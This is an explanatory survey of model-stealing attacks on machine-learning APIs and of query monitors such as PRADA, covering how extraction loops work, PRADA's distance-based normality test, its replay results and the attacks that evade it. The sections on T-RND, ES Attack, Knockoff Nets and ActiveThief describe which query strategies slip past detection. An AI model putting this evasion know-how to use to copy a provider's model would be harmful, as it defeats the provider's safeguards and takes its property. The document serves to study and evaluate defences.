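# Detecting model stealing from query patterns: PRADA, its successors and their tests against adaptive attackers

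## How a model is copied through its API, and what the provider can see

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model's behaviour by querying it and training a new model on the answers. Companies usually sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends an input, called a query, and the service returns a label, a list of probabilities or a passage of text. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, never leave the company's servers, but each answer carries some information about them. With enough answers, a client can train a second model, the substitute model, that behaves much like the original, the target model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, an ordinary technique with many legitimate uses that becomes extraction when the provider has not allowed it.

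*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists altered answers, watermarks and anomaly detection among the defences. Query monitors are a form of anomaly detection that records past queries and judges them together, without changing the answers. The best-known early monitor is PRADA, which tests whether the distances between a client's queries follow the pattern of ordinary use. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) presented it in *PRADA* as the first generic technique for detecting extraction. Whether any such monitor can work depends on the queries an attacker has to send.

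### The extraction loop

Juuti and colleagues described the following general procedure, which covers most model-stealing attacks on classifiers (models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes).

1. The attacker collects a small set of unlabelled inputs, the seed queries, and sends them to the target model.
2. The answers turn the seeds into a labelled training set.
3. The attacker picks an architecture and training settings, and trains a first substitute model on that set. It is usually poor.
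4. With the substitute's help, the attacker chooses or builds new queries. Often these lie near the decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes, because the substitute is least certain there and an answer is worth most.
5. The new answers join the training set and the attacker retrains. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the query budget runs out.

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) points out that the attacker is in effect getting a dataset labelled, which is normally expensive, and that each label takes one query. More queries increase both the bill and the chance that the provider notices. Attackers therefore use machine learning methods that need few labels, such as active learning (querying only the inputs the model is unsure of) and semi-supervised learning (also training on unlabelled inputs).

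When an attacker selects queries cleverly, the provider has a shorter record to examine, but the queries also follow a rule and so may look different from those of a customer who only wants answers. Much of the detection literature relies on this tradeoff.

### Two attacks from 2016

The two attacks that later researchers used as baselines both appeared in 2016, against services and models that were tiny by present standards. They are still the clearest illustrations of the loop, and researchers built the first detectors around them.

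In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models in their own accounts on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Their simplest attack, which needs no loop, recovers a model by solving linear equations. A two-class logistic regression takes an input x of d numbers and returns the probability σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and the weights w and the constant β are secret. Inverting σ gives the value of w·x + β, which is one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries that yield independent equations recover the whole model. Across the test datasets this took 41 queries on average and never more than 113. Extracting a ten-class digit model on Amazon took 650 queries, 70 seconds and about seven cents, and extracting a decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries and a little over ten minutes.

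A provider can counter this by returning only the label, without probabilities. The attacker must then go back to alternating between querying and training. Tramèr and colleagues called one version of this adaptive retraining. The attacker divides the queries evenly into rounds, uses the first round on random points, trains a substitute, and uses each later round on points along the substitute's current decision boundary. For linear two-class models, an average of 827 queries produced a copy that matched the target on more than 99% of tested inputs. Models with more classes needed about 26,000 queries, roughly a hundred times as many as equation solving. Small neural networks needed about 108,000, and for them choosing queries adaptively was barely better than choosing them at random.

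Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, instead used the copy to attack a target whose parameters they could not inspect. They wanted to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, which trained a classifier for them and returned only labels. They ran two attacks, one starting from 150 images from a standard test set and the other from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

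In each round, the attacker computed, for every image already in the set, how the substitute's score for the assigned class would change with each pixel, then shifted every pixel by a fixed step according to the sign of that change. Each shifted image became a new query, so the set doubled each round, and after six rounds the 100 drawn digits had grown to 6,400 images. Substitutes trained on plain random noise had learned nothing useful. The two substitutes trained this way labelled 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly, which is bad for this task. Yet at one strength of alteration, the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the first substitute and 78.72% of those built on the second.

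Papernot and colleagues also described a version that extends only a random sample of the set in later rounds, so that the number of queries stops doubling. Their reasons were quotas and the risk of discovery.

### What counts as a successful copy

A substitute model can misclassify a third of digits and still serve the attacker's purpose, so "the model was stolen" can mean several things. The literature uses three measures of success.

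- **Accuracy on the task** is the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly.
- **Agreement with the target**, or fidelity, is the share of inputs on which substitute and target give the same label, right or wrong.
- **Transfer** is the share of adversarial examples built on the substitute that also fool the target.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) links accuracy and fidelity to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, wants accuracy and has no use for the target's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance, who plans to fool the target later or find out whose data trained it, wants to copy the mistakes too. Since no real target is perfect, the two goals differ. Transfer is a third goal, and a more accurate substitute doesn't always achieve it better.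 In a traffic-sign experiment by Papernot and colleagues, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred as well as or better than those from substitutes with 71.42%.

Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on test data and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. For images, the two results can differ greatly, because almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. Juuti and colleagues used one of the Tramèr attacks, with 102,400 queries, on a much larger digit classifier. Of the attacks they compared at that stage, it had the highest agreement on random points, but its agreement on test images of digits was only 6.3%.

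Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent if it agrees with the original model on every possible input. An attacker often can't achieve this. They prove that for some networks with only two layers, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width. Ordinary training is also too random to produce an exact copy. When they ran the owner's own training procedure twice, randomness in the starting values, the order of the data and even the hardware produced two different models.

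The defender's choice of measure determines how early an alarm has to come. If a monitor stops an attack halfway, the attacker still has half the answers. A copy trained on them may be worthless as a commercial product but good enough for building adversarial examples.

### Three kinds of query

What an attacker sends falls into three groups. Synthetic queries are inputs generated from scratch, like the random points in the Tramèr attacks. Perturbed queries are real inputs that the attacker has altered, like the shifted digits of Papernot and colleagues. Natural queries are real inputs sent unchanged: photographs, product reviews, exam questions. (Usage varies, and many papers, PRADA's among them, file perturbed queries under "synthetic".)

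Every detector rests on some assumption about this mix. Juuti and colleagues assumed an attacker who has few natural samples, so must manufacture most queries, and who controls the distance between one query and the next. That fairly described the attacks they knew, but it doesn't fit every attacker. Jagielski and colleagues consider it natural for an attacker to have plenty of unlabelled data, since the labels are what the attacker is trying to get. They used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a model trained on a billion private ones. Juuti and colleagues also found natural samples more efficient per query than manufactured ones. So the attacker who is harder to tell from a customer may also learn faster, if the data is available.

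Queries used to copy a language model usually look like ordinary use. For example, the attacks in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) use encyclopaedia-like text, reading-comprehension prompts and medical questions, none of which looks odd in a chat service.

### What the provider sees

A provider sees the content, order, timing and volume of queries, and the account that sent each one. It usually has other data as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to attribute copying campaigns. The provider can also compare new traffic with past traffic, most of which is presumably benign.

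The provider cannot see why a client sends its queries. In Liu and colleagues' setup, it also doesn't know how the attacker generates queries, and it has neither the attacker's private model nor labelled examples of attack traffic. If a shop sends 50,000 product photographs to be sorted, and a rival sends the same photographs to train a classifier on the results, the provider receives the same queries from both. The two clients differ only in what they later do with the answers on their own computers.

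A single query therefore reveals little about whether a client is copying the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data. Thousands of honest customers might write that, and Anthropic concedes that it "may seem benign on its own", but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Similarly, one of the shifted digits of 2016 looks like a slightly smudged 7, but a few hundred of them, each at a fixed step from an earlier one, are hard to explain as digits from ordinary mail.

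A sequence of queries can reveal an attack only if it is long enough and differs from what benign clients send. An equation-solving attack that ends after 41 queries gives a monitor almost nothing to judge. Copying a larger model takes thousands of answers or more, which Liu and colleagues see as a chance to catch the attack before the substitute is finished. An attacker can shorten each sequence, however, by dividing the queries among many accounts.

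### Two error rates, and why the second one dominates

Papers on monitors report the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign cases that raise one. A monitor computes a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a detection threshold, so the operator can always increase the detection rate by accepting a higher false-positive rate.

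When few accounts belong to attackers, most alarms can be false even if the monitor's false-positive rate is only 1%. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, attackers control 50 of them, and the monitor catches all 50. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 honest accounts, or about 1,000, so fewer than 5% of the alarms are true. Because the monitor already catches every attacker, improving that share requires a lower false-positive rate. At 0.1%, about a third of the alarms would be true, and at 0.05%, about half would be.

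Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms are real when break-ins on a computer network are rare. The example is a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 benign events, two thirds of alarms are real. If the detection rate drops to 70%, the share only falls to 58%. But if detection stays perfect and the false-positive rate rises to one in a thousand, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem at the level of users. Because so few users are hackers, even a good system may raise an alarm about someone who is probably honest. Acting on every alarm is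 expensive, but the system is pointless if every alarm is ignored.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. Twenty false alarms for each true one may be bearable if a person reviews each flagged account, but if the provider suspends every flagged account, it cuts off a thousand paying customers to stop fifty attackers.

Juuti and colleagues counted false positives per chunk of 50 queries, and Liu and colleagues count them per window of 1,500, so neither rate is per customer. If each window carries a 1% risk of a false alarm and errors are independent, a customer whose traffic fills 50 windows has about a 40% chance of at least one. Real errors probably cluster on a minority of unusual customers, whose chance would then be higher, while most customers' would be lower.

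### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Both error rates describe a particular set of attacks, and attackers can change what they do. Cryptographers assume that the adversary knows how the system works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, made it the guiding principle for testing defences in machine learning. They were writing about adversarial examples, where researchers had broken most published defences soon after publication, but the same reasoning applies to model stealing. Existing attacks were designed around existing defences, so if one fails against a new defence, it may be only because nobody has adapted it yet. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with existing attacks necessary but of very limited use.

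The rule allows secrets, as cryptography allows keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an adversary cannot work it out by querying the system. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) follows this pattern by assuming an attacker who knows the classifier and the detector's whole design and lacks only a secret string of bits. A monitor's detection threshold is a weaker candidate for a secret, because the owner of every suspended account learns something about where the threshold lies. Juuti and colleagues took the strict view in their test and gave the simulated attacker the threshold as well.

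It is probably true that real attackers often do not know how the monitor works, and that a provider gains some time by keeping this secret. A detector that stops careless attackers has some value, but its success against them is no basis for predicting how well it will work once attackers try to evade it.

A test of a query monitor must also check whether an adaptive attacker, who knows the monitor and changes the queries to avoid an alarm, still obtains a working substitute. A complete result therefore includes whether the monitor raised an alarm, how many additional queries the evasion took, and how much it reduced the quality of the copy. An evasion that ruins the copy counts as a success for the defender.

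## How PRADA works and which known attacks it caught

### Monitors for decision trees

Before PRADA, researchers had built query monitors for decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a chain of questions about its features, such as whether a customer's income exceeds some figure. Each chain ends in a leaf, which covers a box-shaped region of the space of possible inputs, so it is fairly easy to measure how much of a tree a client has seen.

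Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, turned this into a percentage that they called the extraction status. Their first method trains a separate tree on one client's queries and answers, much as an attacker would. It then compares that tree T_u with the owner's tree T_O on a validation set S that the owner supplies:

status = 100 × IG(S, T_u) / IG(S, T_O)

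Information gain (IG) is the amount by which sorting the validation inputs into a tree's leaves reduces uncertainty about their classes. Their second method needs fewer resources. For each leaf, it stores only the smallest box that contains the client's queries, and it adds up how much of each class's volume those boxes fill. Both methods can pool accounts. In one test, ten accounts attacked the same tree with 1,000 queries each. The status was 28% for one account, 51% for three accounts together and 69% for five.

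Juuti and colleagues also discuss a 2018 monitor by Quiring, Arp and Rieck that borrows an idea from digital watermarking and counts queries that fall close to a boundary between classes. On five small datasets, the monitor stopped a tree-stealing attack after the attacker had recovered 9% to 20% of the leaves.

These methods did not carry over to neural networks. A network has no leaves, and its decision boundary curves through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where volume is a poor measure of coverage. For example, an image of a handwritten digit with 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, and a client whose queries spanned 90% of the range of every pixel would fill only 0.9^784 of the volume, or about one part in 10^36. Training an imitation model for each client is possible in principle, but with networks it would take a great deal of computation, and Kesarwani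 and colleagues left it to future work. Pal, Gupta and colleagues later wrote in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) that the monitor cannot be extended to neural networks.

Juuti and colleagues' second objection, which also applies to trees, was that an honest client may explore a large part of the input space, and nobody had measured how often this would cause a false alarm. The extraction status measures how much a client could have learned, which could be a great deal for a heavy honest user. PRADA uses only the spacing of a client's queries, not the amount learned.

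### The distances PRADA records

For each client, PRADA stores some past queries, grouped by the class the target model assigned them. Juuti and colleagues call the stored queries of one class its growing set. PRADA also keeps a single list of distances, D, for all classes.

1. The target model classifies the query as usual. Call the predicted class c.
2. If the growing set for c is empty, the query goes into it, and PRADA records no distance.
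3. Otherwise PRADA measures the distance from the query to every member of that growing set and adds the smallest one to D. For images it uses the Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences.
4. If this smallest distance exceeds a threshold for the class, the query joins the growing set. PRADA then resets the threshold to the mean minus the standard deviation of the distances at which the members joined.
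5. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside outliers (values more than three standard deviations from the mean) and tests whether the rest look normally distributed, that is, whether they follow the familiar bell curve. If they deviate too far, it raises an alarm. It repeats the test with each further query.

The threshold in step 4 decides only what PRADA stores. The detection threshold, written δ, belongs to step 5.

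As a one-dimensional example, suppose a client sends the numbers 0, 10, 4 and 4.5, and the model puts them all in the same class.

| Query | Smallest distance to a stored query | Stored? | Class threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | yes | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0.56 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.56 |

The first member has no distance, so PRADA records 0 for it. After the second query, the joining distances are 0 and 10. Their mean and standard deviation are both 5, so the threshold is 0. After the third query, the distances are 0, 10 and 4. Their mean is 4.67 and their standard deviation is 4.11 (dividing by the number of values), so the threshold is about 0.56. The next query, 4.5, is 0.5 from the stored 4. PRADA adds 0.5 to D but does not store the query, because 0.5 is below the threshold. D now contains 10, 4 and 0.5.

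PRADA thus records a near-duplicate's distance without storing the image. This matters because the Papernot attack sends many near-duplicates, all about equally far from their originals. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack shifts each pixel by 0.1. If all 784 pixels of a digit shift, the new image lies √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from the old one, whatever the digit looks like. (Pixels that are already black or white may have no room to move, which shortens the distance a little.) Distances between digits handwritten by different people can vary widely, but when the attacker runs out of real digits and starts shifting them, many nearly equal values appear in D.

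An earlier version of PRADA used the same growing sets, but it compared how fast they grew in consecutive windows of 25 queries and raised an alarm when the rate changed abruptly. Juuti and colleagues then replaced this check with the test for a normal distribution. All the results below are for the later version.

### The Shapiro-Wilk statistic

Samuel Shapiro and Martin Wilk published their test of normality in 1965. Juuti and colleagues chose it from three standard candidates. Given n distances with mean d̄, it sorts them from the smallest, d₍₁₎, to the largest, d₍ₙ₎, and computes

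W = (a₁d₍₁₎ + a₂d₍₂₎ + … + aₙd₍ₙ₎)² / [(d₁ − d̄)² + … + (dₙ − d̄)²]

The coefficients a₁ to aₙ depend only on n. For a sample of n values from a normal distribution, sorted from smallest to largest, m is the list of expected values and V is the matrix of covariances. The coefficients are V⁻¹m, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. W is the square of the correlation between the sorted distances and the coefficients. It is close to 1 if the distances fit a normal distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below δ.

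For the three distances in the example, the coefficients are −0.707, 0 and 0.707, and W is (0.707 × 9.5)² / 46.2, or about 0.98. We can't infer anything about the client from this, since W for three values can never be lower than 0.75. A small sample is consistent with almost any distribution, which is a good reason to wait for 100 distances.

Doubling every distance, or adding 5 to each, leaves W unchanged, so PRADA responds to the shape of the distribution and not to how close together the queries are. It also ignores the order in which the distances arrived, so it can detect an attacker's switch from real images to altered ones only because the switch leaves a mixture of two different distributions in the list.

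W can also be high when the distances are far from normal. Distances spread evenly between two limits look nothing like a bell curve, but in a large sample they give a W of about 0.955. Two tight clusters of equal size give about 0.64. Juuti and colleagues used cutoffs δ between 0.87 and 0.96, so in practice a client passes if its distances form roughly one hump without a very long tail. Statisticians normally convert W into a probability that takes the sample size into account. With thousands of real distances, that test would reject nearly every client, because no real data are exactly normal. A fixed cutoff on W avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it.

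### Are ordinary distances normal?

In their 2019 conference slides, Juuti and colleagues start from the fact that the distances between random points in a space fit a normal distribution. They assume that a benign client's queries come consistently from one source, so the distances between them also fit a normal distribution. They expect an attacker's queries to concentrate on a few areas, which makes the distances deviate from that distribution.

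PRADA starts from the fact that distances between random points in a space with many dimensions are roughly normally distributed. This holds because the squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. However, PRADA records the distance to the nearest stored query, which is the minimum of many distances, and minimums follow different distributions. *PRIVET* (2025), a paper on detecting whether generated data sits too close to real data, explains that as the number of samples grows, nearest-neighbour distances approach either a Weibull or a Gumbel distribution, depending on how common very small distances are. Both are generally lopsided.

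PRADA's removal of outliers may be what makes workable its assumption that benign clients' distances are normally distributed, because it lets some skewed distributions pass. In a large sample from an exact Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, W is about 0.94, low enough to cause a false alarm at the thresholds Juuti and colleagues chose for digits. Discarding everything more than three standard deviations from the mean, as PRADA does, raises W to about 0.97, and the client passes.

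Real traffic departs from the theory in other ways too. PRADA pools the distances for all classes, although handwritten 1s resemble each other more than handwritten 8s do. The first queries in a class have few stored neighbours, so their distances tend to be large, and later distances shrink as the growing set fills up. *PRIVET* also predicts that the scale of nearest-neighbour distances depends on the density of the data around each point. A benign client's distances therefore come from a mixture of many distributions, and no theorem guarantees that the mixture has a single peak. The assumption has to be checked separately for each model and each kind of customer.

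PRADA has an advantage over detectors that compare queries with the target's training data, which tend to flag any client whose images come from a different camera or country. PRADA compares a client's queries only with each other, so unusual inputs don't cause false alarms as long as they are consistently unusual.

### The replay tests

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two image classifiers. One classified digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images, with about 98% accuracy on test images. The other classified 43 kinds of German road sign from the GTSRB collection, at 32 by 32 pixels, with about 95% accuracy. The researchers recorded the queries of four attacks and fed them to the monitor one at a time in their original order.

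Two of the attacks, Tramèr and Papernot, date from 2016. The Tramèr attack starts with thousands of random points and searches along lines between them for the decision boundary. The Papernot attack starts with ten real images per class and shifts their pixels by up to a tenth of the pixel range. Juuti and colleagues designed the other two, T-RND and COLOR. T-RND also starts with ten real images per class, but it pushes each one towards a randomly chosen other class and shifts pixels by up to a quarter of the range. COLOR, which they ran only against the road-sign model, randomly brightens or darkens each colour channel of an image.

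The benign traffic came from 30 simulated clients, each sending about 6,000 queries. Some sent random selections from MNIST or GTSRB. Others sent Belgian road signs or digits collected by the US Postal Service, to check that data from another source would also pass as benign. Some sent pure random noise, and some sent German road signs in the order a camera had photographed them.

The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when the alarm went off, for each detection threshold. The false-positive rate is per chunk of 50 benign queries.

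| Target and δ | False positives | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not run |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, photo sequences left out | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

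When PRADA caught an attack, it usually did so quickly. The attackers had 100 real digits or 430 real road signs, and most alarms came within a few dozen queries of using these up. PRADA could hardly have been faster on digits. The first query in each of the ten classes yields no distance, so D cannot hold more than 100 distances before the 111th query, and the alarm for the Papernot attack came at query 120.

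PRADA took longer to detect the Tramèr attack because the attack's first 5,000 queries are random points, which make highly consistent traffic. PRADA therefore does not flag a client that sends 5,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, though a person looking at the traffic would have stopped the attack within minutes. The delay does the defender little harm, because the attack barely works on networks of this size.

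The quality of the copy an attacker already has when PRADA raises the alarm is a greater concern. Juuti and colleagues suggest estimating it from a substitute trained on the real images alone. On digits, the Papernot attacker's copy would agree with the target on 40.0% of test images, compared with 95.1% if the attack ran to the end. The T-RND attacker, who trains more carefully by trying several learning rates and training lengths on the real images, would already have 82.9% agreement, compared with 97.9% at the end. An alarm after 140 queries therefore comes too late to prevent a fairly good copy of a digit classifier.

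Stopping an attack at PRADA's alarm does protect against adversarial examples. Juuti and colleagues also measured targeted transfer, the share of altered images that make the target give the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. For T-RND on digits, targeted transfer would have been 6.5% if the attack had stopped at the alarm, compared with 39.3% at the end. Road signs are a harder task, and the real images alone gave 32.0% agreement and 16.9% targeted transfer.

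### The missed attack and the choice of threshold

The abstract of the PRADA paper states that the monitor "can detect all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives". The results support the literal claim, since PRADA caught both prior attacks, Tramèr's and Papernot's, on both targets at thresholds that raised no false alarms. The claim does not cover T-RND because that attack was new, so the abstract omits that PRADA missed it on road signs at thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90.

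T-RND, the attack PRADA missed, also produced the adversarial examples that transferred best. Run to the end against the road-sign model, it achieved 84.8% targeted transfer, compared with 41.1% for Papernot's attack and 27.5% for COLOR. Juuti and colleagues attribute the miss to the large shift, which put each altered sign so far from its original that the resulting distances happened to resemble those between real signs in this dataset. They had chosen the large shift to make adversarial examples transfer better, not to evade detection, although on road signs it lowered the copy's agreement with the target.

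Raising δ to 0.94 catches T-RND after 440 queries, ten after it starts altering images, but it also causes many false alarms on clients that send photographs in sequence. GTSRB contains up to 30 shots of the same physical sign, taken as a car drives towards it. Shots of the same sign lie much closer together than shots of different signs, so the distances are scattered, much as they are under attack. Juuti and colleagues left these clients out when they calculated the 0.1% false-alarm rate for this threshold. A higher threshold can only add alarms, so the drop from 0.6% at 0.90 is due entirely to the omission.

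A car with a camera is a typical customer for a road-sign classifier. Ordinary customers of other services may also send video frames, or several snapshots of one product. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA perhaps cannot be deployed reliably in every scenario, and in their slides they call robust detection "still an open problem".

The zeros in the false-positive column are also weaker evidence than they seem. Juuti and colleagues recommend setting δ during a training period with only benign traffic, at the highest value that raises no false alarm. A threshold chosen this way necessarily has no false positives on the data used to choose it. A provider needs to know the rate among new clients, and 30 simulated clients cannot establish it. Even if they had been a random sample of real customers, no alarms among 30 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. For a service with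 100,000 accounts and 50 attackers, even a 1% rate is too high, because it would flag about 1,000 legitimate accounts.

### Replays by other researchers

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) compared its own detector with PRADA. It tested the Papernot attack and a version of T-RND on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. It simulated 10,000 benign users, and 10,000 attackers for each attack. The test was far larger than PRADA's original one, but every benign user drew queries from the target's own test images.

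| Target | Queries seen | δ | False positives | Papernot caught | T-RND caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.818 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.973 | 0.05% | 96.7% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 0.550 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.953 | 0.03% | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The zeros at 100 queries shouldn't count against PRADA, because it needs more than 100 distances before it tests anything. The zeros at 500 queries on CIFAR-100 are more serious. With 100 classes, a client sends only about five images per class in 500 queries, so most distances come from growing sets that are still nearly empty. The distances in benign sequences were then so far from a normal distribution that δ had to drop to 0.550 to avoid false alarms. At 500 queries, the scores of attackers and benign users overlapped almost completely, so no other threshold would have helped much.

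By 1,000 queries, PRADA separated attackers from benign users well. A randomly chosen attacker had a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign user more than 99% of the time. Yet about three in ten attackers still went undetected, because the threshold δ had to stay below the scores of nearly all benign users, including the most unusual. The results also show that no single δ is right for a given model, because the suitable value depends on the length of the record. PRADA as published keeps δ fixed while the record grows.

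An alarm after 500 or 1,000 queries is still early in an attack of 50,000. But these attacks were already weak against colour photographs. With the full 50,000 queries and access to the target's probabilities, the Papernot copy of the CIFAR-10 model reached 41.00% accuracy and the T-RND copy 43.33%, while the target scored 94.36%.

PRADA did worse against an attack that needs no real images. *ES Attack* (2020) generates every query from random noise and improves the images as the substitute learns. When 300,000 queries from the first five rounds of an attack on an MNIST model were passed through PRADA, it flagged none of them. Without any defence, the attack produced a substitute with 92.03% accuracy, so it did not have to sacrifice accuracy to avoid detection. The paper suggests that the distances between its images were too small for PRADA to notice, but this is doubtful because W does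 not depend on the size of the distances. It seems more likely that the distances were close to a normal distribution because the images all started as noise from one normal distribution. Juuti and colleagues had assumed that an attacker's distances would deviate from a normal distribution, and these evidently did not deviate enough for PRADA to flag them.

### Memory, running time and what to do after an alarm

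PRADA has to store past queries in full because it measures distances between raw inputs. Juuti and colleagues estimated the memory needed per client from the size of the growing sets. An image of a digit takes up 561 bytes on average, and an image of a road sign 9.3 kilobytes.

| Client | Queries stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot or T-RND attacker, digits, at the alarm | 98 | 55 kB |
| Papernot or T-RND attacker, road signs, at the alarm | 343 | 3.2 MB |
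| Benign, MNIST digits, 6,000 queries | 3,374 | 1.9 MB |
| Benign, postal digits, 6,000 queries | 1,804 | 1.0 MB |
| Benign, German road signs, 6,000 queries | 3,025 | 28.1 MB |
| Benign, Belgian road signs, 6,000 queries | 3,254 | 30.2 MB |

Honest clients need the most storage because they are not cut off. PRADA stores between 30% and 56% of their queries, although the share falls as the sets fill up. A few gigabytes for a few hundred simultaneous clients is reasonable, as Juuti and colleagues say. At 30 MB each, 100,000 accounts would need about 3 terabytes, which is also affordable. But these figures are for images only 32 pixels wide, and a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size for image classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels.

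Running time is a bigger obstacle, because PRADA compares each query with every stored query of its class. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured an average of 0.470 seconds for PRADA on a graphics processor with records of 500 queries, compared with 0.001 seconds for their own detector. *ES Attack* also calls PRADA's response time impractical for a provider. A provider could answer queries without waiting for PRADA's result, but any alarm would then come slightly later.

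In principle, the method works for any input type that has a distance measure. Juuti and colleagues suggest differences in decibels for audio and the sum of absolute differences for malware features. Changing the measure changes the distribution of distances between benign queries, so the provider would have to repeat the normality check and choose δ again.

The PRADA paper suggests two responses to an alarm. The provider can block the client, which works well if the model runs inside a single customer's device and has only one client. On a public service, an attacker can continue from another account. The provider can also keep answering but return the class that the model ranks second or third. The attacker may then conclude that the query has crossed a decision boundary, and the substitute model learns a boundary in the wrong place. An earlier version of the paper advises against random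 answers, because their inconsistency might alert the attacker.

False alarms do much more harm when the provider responds with misleading answers than when it blocks the account. A blocked customer will complain, and the provider can correct the mistake, but a customer who is given the second most likely class has no way of knowing that anything is wrong. In the road-sign tests, PRADA was most likely to wrongly flag clients sending pictures from a moving car.

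## Attacks that send natural data, and the detectors built to catch them

### Copying a model with other people's photographs

PRADA works against attackers who send mostly synthetic queries, because these leave a pattern in the distances between queries. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes an attacker who takes photographs from a large public collection, sends them to the target unchanged, and trains a substitute on the answers. The attacker does not know the target's training data, how it is built, or even what its output classes stand for. Random photographs with little connection to the target's task still give a working copy, and the paper reports a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

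A picture of a teapot can help teach a model to tell birds apart because the target answers every image with a probability for each of its 200 classes, and those numbers reflect what the network has learned about shapes and textures. If the target returns only its top label, much of this information is lost. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, tested the attack with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Their copy of a bird classifier reached 54.8% accuracy when it learned from probabilities and 18.0% when it learned from labels. The difference was much smaller for a copy of a road-sign classifier, which reached 92.4% with probabilities and 91.6% with labels.

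The attack also depends on the attacker starting with a network already trained on ImageNet, and it works best when the target's owner started the same way. Against a small road-sign network that its owner had trained from scratch to 91.5% accuracy, the copy reached only 54.5%. The choice of photographs affects the copy's accuracy too. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the other classifiers, the copies' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%.

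*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) added a way to choose which public images to send. The attacker trains a substitute on the first answers and uses it to pick the next batch, for example the images whose labels the substitute predicts with least confidence, or images that lie far apart. The attack needed only 10% to 30% of the samples in the public collections, worked on text as well as images, and evaded PRADA. Knockoff Nets is still a standard test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses it as one of its two extraction attacks.

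In both attacks, the distance between two queries is the distance between two images in the public collection. An ActiveThief attacker has some influence on these distances by choosing which images to send, but cannot place a query at a fixed step from an earlier one. PRADA assumes that a benign client's queries come consistently from one source, and a hundred thousand ImageNet photographs satisfy that assumption at least as well as a real customer's queries do.

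### PRADA's results on natural queries

In the large replay test by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, PRADA caught, after 500 queries, over 94% of the attackers who altered images to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. With the same threshold and number of queries, it caught 4.4% of Knockoff attackers who sent CIFAR-100 images and 1.6% of those who sent images from a reduced version of ImageNet. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it caught no Knockoff attackers, even after 1,000 queries. A different threshold would not have helped there, because a randomly chosen attacker had a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign user only 13% or 28% of the time, depending on the images sent. The attackers' distances usually fitted a bell curve better than the benign users' did.

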